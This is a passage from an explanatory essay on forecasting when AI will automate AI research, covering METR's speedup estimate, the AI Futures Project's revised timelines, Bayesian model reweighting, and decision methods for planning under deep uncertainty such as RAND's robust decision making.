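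The published graph can also be read in more than one way. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which fit the data quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), explains that the unreleased AIs rule out a jump with no change in slope. With only the released AIs, one could still argue that Mythos was a single step and that the rate of progress hadn't changed.

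### From a doubling to a speedup due to AI

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into a speedup of 1.7 due to AI. The simplest calculation gives the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the acceleration is 0.9. AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have produced a speedup of about 1.7. The next table repeats this calculation for several of the published estimates, and also shows the results if AI accounts for only half of the acceleration.

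| Estimate of overall acceleration | Speedup due to AI if its share is 80% | If its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4, all developers | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.5, lower end of METR's interval | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.63, dprkay's slope after a jump | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.9, METR's main estimate | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2.8, upper end of METR's interval | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Even a speedup near the middle of this range would mean that AI helps researchers far more than one would guess from the number. Cotra's argument begins with the growth of effective compute, to which algorithms used to contribute a and training compute c. If that growth doubles while training compute still contributes c, algorithms must contribute 2a + c, or 2 + c/a times as much as before. This multiple is 3 if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as training compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three to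 allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share in it.

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so their labour is only one of the inputs to better algorithms. In a simple economic model where labour and computing for experiments matter equally,

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing for experiments)

Tripling the rate with the same computers therefore requires nine times the labour, and doubling it requires four times. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal AIs make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to her figure, though such reports can easily be too high.

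Under the formula, more experiments could also explain the acceleration. If computing for experiments rose to twice its old trend, tripling the rate would take only four and a half times the labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers extra computing for experiments a likely cause. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company can also use its chips for experiments. If he is right, AI's share could be well below 80%, and the middle column of the table would overstate AI's contribution.

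### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

Each simulation run in the AI Futures Model draws a random set of parameters and calculates how fast AI advances from then on. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept the equations and parameter ranges from August but discarded the runs that didn't match a speedup of about 1.7 in November 2026. Few runs remained, because even Kokotajlo's version had given a speedup that large a probability of less than 4%.

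In the surviving runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that SAR would arrive before 2029. The group then also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the dates later because the speedup in most of the surviving runs had risen more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

Lifland and colleagues compared this with several simpler methods. One extrapolates research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments that are worth running.

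| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, matching runs only | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of AI's effect on their productivity | Mid-2028 |

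A simple model by Tom Davidson, whose earlier work had updated the Biological Anchors forecast, also predicted SAR in 2027. It assumed that better software alone is enough for an intelligence explosion.

The full model gives the earliest date for two reasons. It allows AI to speed up research further in the coming months, which most of the simple methods don't. And in the typical surviving run, AI's research taste had already matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. The evidence that AI has reached this level is mixed. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cited in August, put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. METR's finding that AI can't yet contribute much on its own to the hardest parts of training fits less well with AI having reached that level.

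The authors said they published their new forecast of SAR in 2027 quickly because of the urgency. They also said the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions.

They also looked for the source of the August model's error, considering both wrong parameters and wrong equations, but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerns coding as AI nears the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise suggests that AI's help with coding may have been stronger than expected, or that AI may have become better at research itself. The dates depend on which of these happened. A company could get a large speedup from excellent coding tools but still need its researchers if its AIs remained poor at deciding what to investigate.

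### Whether to trust the runs that matched

Discarding the runs that didn't match the event is ordinary Bayesian updating within a single model. If the equations are right and the parameter ranges were reasonable, a forecaster should rely on the runs that remain. But this procedure assumes the equations are right even though an event to which the model assigned a very low probability has just occurred.

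The battery airliner shows how this can go wrong. Doubling every five, ten or twenty years means improving by about 15%, 7% or 4% a year. Suppose energy per kilogram rises by 15% next year because manufacturers adopt a new material. Only the runs with a five-year doubling time match, so the median arrival date moves from 2046 to 2036. But if the gain is a one-off and batteries then go back to doubling every ten years, the airliner arrives only about a year earlier. The model has no term for one-off gains, so it can fit the 15% rise only with a faster trend. A jump to larger AIs, as in dprkay's version of METR's graph, would cause the same error in a model that assumes steady progress.

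A full update also reduces the weight on the model that did badly. Suppose a reader had given 80% of the weight to a model that put the event at 4%, and 20% to a rival that put it at 30%. By the usual formula for Bayesian weights, the first model's new weight is

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2) = 0.032 / 0.092 = 0.35

The favoured model's weight falls from 80% to about 35%. Suppose that, after accounting for the event, this model gives a 90% chance of SAR by the end of 2027 and the rival gives 40%. The combined chance is then 57%, compared with 80% under the old weights. A forecaster who filters the runs but keeps the old weights gives too much weight to the favoured model, which had rated the event much less likely than the rival did.

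The rival model's forecast must predate the event. Afterward, anyone can construct a model that would have assigned the event a 30% probability, and such a model should start with very little weight.

The fall to 35% also assumes that the true speedup was at least 1.7, but METR only estimated it. Suppose METR would report an estimate like this one 60% of the time if the true speedup were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. Under the first model, the probability of such a report is then 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1, or 12%, and under the rival it is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%. The first model's weight therefore falls only to 66%. For the same reason, the filter should keep some runs with speedups below 1.7.

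The February 2027 median is a sound estimate of what the August model implies if its equations hold, but it shouldn't be anyone's whole forecast, and the authors didn't treat it as one. The simple extrapolations provide some protection against an error in the equations, though less than their number suggests, because the research-taste method is a simplified version of the same model and most of the others use data from Anthropic.

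### Objections to the new dates

Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but soon came to think that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. His main objection concerns Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate AI research, but argue that it will take much longer to reach expertise in every other field, for instance because somebody has to collect data in each one. METR's report on the automation of AI research has no evidence about that later step, so it gives them little reason to change their minds.

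Davidson partly disagrees. He sees a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, and a moderate one to expect progress to accelerate after that. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which produces still more capable AI, and the report contains evidence about how strong this loop is. But even a strong loop inside AI research doesn't produce data from hospitals or factories, so Tadepalli's objection still counts against the group's dates for TED-AI, though much less against its dates for SAR.

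Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts with figures OpenAI and Google have released on how well AI performs the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Time horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as those inside either company.

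A constant 33-fold gap would only push the forecast dates back by about five doublings, or 20 months if time horizons double every four months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply, and a widening gap is a more serious problem. Real projects are messier than METR's self-contained tasks, and METR's estimate for Anthropic likewise covers only well-specified tasks. Naam's comparison doesn't contradict METR's finding about test scores, but it casts doubt on the inference from faster-rising scores to an AI that can replace researchers. Every method in the group's comparison relies on that inference in some form.

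Others thought the forecasters had been too slow before November. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, whereas the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. He argues that anyone shocked by METR's report had failed to take earlier evidence seriously, but he also worries that some people are now overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

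His complaint suggests another check on a forecaster. Someone who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it now, so revisions should be about equally likely to go in either direction. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April 2026, after moving them later during 2025, it reminded readers that it had promised updates in both directions. Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier again in August and in November. If each direction were equally likely, three moves in a row would go the same way one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that he had been reacting too slowly.

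If nobody deliberately slows development and 2027 ends without SAR, the filtered model should lose much of its weight, while the extrapolation that gave mid-2028 would still be consistent with events.

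## Planning without a single probability distribution

Events may eventually show which timeline model deserves the most weight, but planners often have to decide before then. A government that wants experienced AI inspectors by 2032 has to hire them years earlier, while its advisers still disagree about the models. The advisers could average their probabilities, or they could keep the models separate and look for a plan that does tolerably well under all of them.

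### Several distributions at once

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) rejects the view that some evidence is too vague to support any single probability. He illustrates the view with a stranger in the street who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to give an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

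Some philosophers represent belief with a set of probability distributions, without assigning weights to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has one distribution. If three models give AGI by 2030 a chance of 5%, 20% and 80%, the result is a range from 5% to 80%. When evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' theorem. People who doubt that model structures can be given meaningful probabilities have a reason to keep the range instead of averaging the estimates.

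A range doesn't pick a plan, so the committee also needs a decision rule. The worst-case rule finds the distribution under which each plan does worst, and chooses the plan whose worst result is best. The regret rule compares each plan with the best one available under the same distribution. With E_p(a) for the expected benefit of plan a under distribution p,

regret of a under p = (highest E_p of any available plan) − E_p(a)

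The rule chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

In experiments, many people choose as the worst-case rule would. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. These people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think the chance of drawing blue is below one-third. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if that chance is above one-third. No single probability distribution fits both choices, but the worst-case rule does, because in each pair the bet with known odds has the better worst case.

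### Three models and three plans

Suppose a government has to spend a fixed budget on AI safety. A crash programme buys measures that will be ready within two years. A long programme trains people and builds institutions over ten years, and a split budget funds some of each. The table shows invented scores for the expected benefit of each plan under three timeline models. The weighted average uses weights of 20% for the fast model and 40% for each of the other two.

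| Plan | Fast model | Middle model | Slow model | Worst result | Largest regret | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 40 | 45 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 42 |
| Split budget | 25 | 65 | 70 | 25 | 30 | 59 |
| Long programme | 0 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 72 |

The worst-case rule chooses the crash programme, the regret rule chooses the split budget, and the weighted average favours the long programme.

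Both rules have awkward features. Planners using the worst-case rule would still choose the crash programme even if only one expert in a thousand believed the fast model. Under the regret rule, adding a plan that nobody would adopt can change which plan is chosen. For example, an emergency plan might score 90 under the fast model and 0 under the others. Its largest regret is 100, which rules it out, but including it raises the split budget's largest regret to 65. Planners would then choose the crash programme, whose largest regret is still 60.

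Planners can also calculate how much weight on the fast model would change which option has the highest average. With the remaining weight split equally between the other two models, the long programme has the highest average if the fast model gets less than about 47%. The split budget is best from there to 62.5%, and the crash programme is best above that. Two advisers who give the fast model 10% and 40% can therefore agree on the long programme.

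### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND built a planning method around this kind of agreement. The method grew out of an argument about the organisation's combat simulations. When a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying the simulations provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions.

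*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, proposed using models to test plans rather than predict the future. In robust decision making, analysts run a plan through thousands of plausible futures and search the results for the conditions that make it fail. They then revise the plan, often by adding measures that start only if some observable quantity crosses a threshold. A plan is robust if it does well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures.

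In a 2012 study, the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states applied the method to the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. They combined past river flows, climate projections and assumptions about demand into 23,508 futures and simulated each one to 2060. Existing management could fail the states that rely on Lake Mead if the river's long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep.) The states could watch for those conditions without agreeing on a climate forecast.

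The study then tested four packages of measures, including conservation, reuse of wastewater and desalination. In each simulation, the next measure began when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below a threshold. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year, while a package with more environmental measures cost $4.75–5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. The states went ahead with the least-regret options.

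None of the packages was enough in many of the driest futures. A follow-up analysis at RAND found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply is around 30%, the region probably needs more drastic measures, such as new water markets. The planners therefore still need probability at the end of the process, but they only have to judge whether the chance of one danger has passed a threshold, which is much easier than agreeing on a full distribution.

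*Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) cites the drought's unexpected severity and length as evidence that the basin needs such methods. *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Bonham, 2023) applied them to the negotiations over managing the river after 2026. Their use in real negotiations shows that people find them practical, but not that the river is better off than it would have been with ordinary forecasts. Few studies have tested whether these methods improve decisions.

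### RAND's advice on AI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AI. They want governments to prepare for an early AGI the way defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Planners would use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, not to set a date to plan around. Britain already has AI scenarios, which officials first developed in 2023. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, departments across government have used them widely.

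Some investments, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems, are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, while the value of others depends on the date. Sarma and colleagues advise security agencies to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and to act once a dangerous capability exists, even if no company has released it. Employment policy can respond to job losses as they occur, but governments must first build benefit and retraining systems, which takes years.

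They don't accept that too much preparation always does less harm than too little. Premature rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because the harms of being unprepared are more vivid, and because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted.

Their advice also includes triggers for reassessment, observable events that should make an agency revisit its assumptions. Two examples are AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on plans that assume AGI is far away. But Sarma and colleagues warn against trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years without dramatic change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances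 nobody can fully foresee.

A trigger that only starts a review is easier to set but also easier to ignore. Both example triggers are also hard to measure. METR's time horizon measurements become unreliable well below several weeks, and its estimate of AI's contribution to research at Anthropic was rough. Agencies would be wise to also schedule reviews on fixed dates, so that the reviews don't depend on a measurement that may never be clear.

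### "Broad Timelines"

Toby Ord, who co-wrote "Probing the Improbable", argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should lead everyone to adopt a broad distribution. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years. Unlike the defenders of sets of probabilities, he accepts a single distribution, but he objects to planning around a single date taken from it.

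Kokotajlo's forecast at the time gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. A plan designed only for the most likely term would not cover the other 65%.

Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because certainty will probably come too late for anything but a crude response. He wants governments to hedge by giving early dates more attention than their probability alone would justify.

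He thinks people who already work on AI safety may have the opposite problem, and neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. Work done now may still be worth more because fewer people are doing it. Forethought therefore recommends a portfolio of projects, some aimed at early dates and others at late ones.

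One reader agreed that the distribution should be wide but thought most people should still focus on early dates. They gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years. If that milestone is the deadline, Ord's book keeps only half its value. The reader also argued that early arrival is more dangerous, that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, and that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late. Another reader doubted that such work is harmless, because AI companies use the prospect of early AGI to justify racing ahead.

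Another objection was that Ord's threshold combines AI able to take over the world, mass permanent unemployment and a doubling of technological progress, which could arrive years apart. Ord agreed, but replied that a more measurable milestone would need a second forecast to connect it with the dangers people must prepare for. The case for a portfolio still holds, because even the reader who favoured early dates gave substantial probability to late ones. The dispute is about how much work should go into preparing for each, and a community can divide its effort between them even if each member specialises.

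### Do plans imply weights anyway?

Critics of sets of probabilities can point out that choosing a plan amounts to choosing weights for the models. A government that adopts the split budget acts as if it gave the fast model between 47% and 62.5% of the weight, if the other two models share the rest equally. On this view, the government might as well state the weight it gives the fast model so that others can criticise it.

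Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, give defenders a partial answer. They studied a decision-maker who uses the worst-case rule and takes advice from experts who do the same. If the decision-maker respects the experts' agreement in a natural sense, the decisions imply a set of possible weights on the experts instead of one exact list. Suppose the government considers weights from 10% to 60% on the fast model. The lowest weighted averages are then 42 for the split budget, 41 for the crash programme and 36 for the long programme, so a government using the worst-case rule now chooses the split budget. Weights still matter, as the critics say, but a planner can state a range of them instead of exact values.

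Always using the midpoint of the range would remove the difficulty, but it would also make the range pointless, since a probability of 10–80% would be treated as exactly 45%. Elga finds it strange that evidence too vague to determine a probability should determine the exact price of a bet.

### Inaction and inconsistent choices

Elga's main objection uses two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. With a 10–80% chance of rain, A's expected value is between −$5 and $12.50, and B's is between −$7.50 and $10. Someone who applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately refuses both, although accepting both guarantees a $5 gain.

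In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler replied, as did other philosophers, that some rules for sets of probabilities do forbid refusing both bets. Elga later accepted this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but other defenders argue that the rule gives odd results elsewhere. The practical answer for planners is to judge whole sequences of decisions. Someone who applies the worst-case rule to the two bets together accepts both and gains a certain $5. A government that considers short-term and long-term measures in separate meetings could similarly reject both, each because of a different model, and never consider the combination. Robust decision making reduces this risk by testing complete strategies, including the later steps, though a new government may not carry out those steps.

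Ranges can also become an excuse for doing nothing. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, agree that people facing uncertainty often do nothing, and they recommend policies that can change with circumstances. One example is a limit on the cost of cutting emissions, which lets a government start before it knows how expensive the cuts will be. Doing nothing is also a plan, so it belongs in the table with its own worst result and regret. Still, Bradley, whose thesis defends sets of probabilities and applies them to climate decisions, concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are "inevitably difficult".

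### Evidence for early dates

A wide range may also hide what forecasters have learned. Expert disagreement is a weaker reason for a wide range if some experts have better records, and superforecasters and the public have recently underestimated AI progress more than AI specialists have. The forecasts behind a broad distribution can go out of date quickly. Ord used Kokotajlo's forecast of a 27% chance of top-expert AI by 2028, but by November Kokotajlo's group put the chance before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

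Defenders can reply that a range should move with the evidence. Suppose the government gives the fast model 10–40% of the weight, and something happens that is three times as likely under that model as under either of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the range becomes 25–67%. The long programme was the best choice throughout the old range but not throughout the new one, so the government has a reason to reconsider.

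This works only if the original range excludes the extremes. If the government starts with 0–100%, Bayes' theorem leaves it at 0–100% whatever happens, which philosophers call belief inertia. A planner who claims to know nothing about the timing of AGI therefore can't learn from METR's measurements or anyone else's. Ord's distribution avoids this problem because it gives early dates definite probabilities, which he can raise when the evidence changes.
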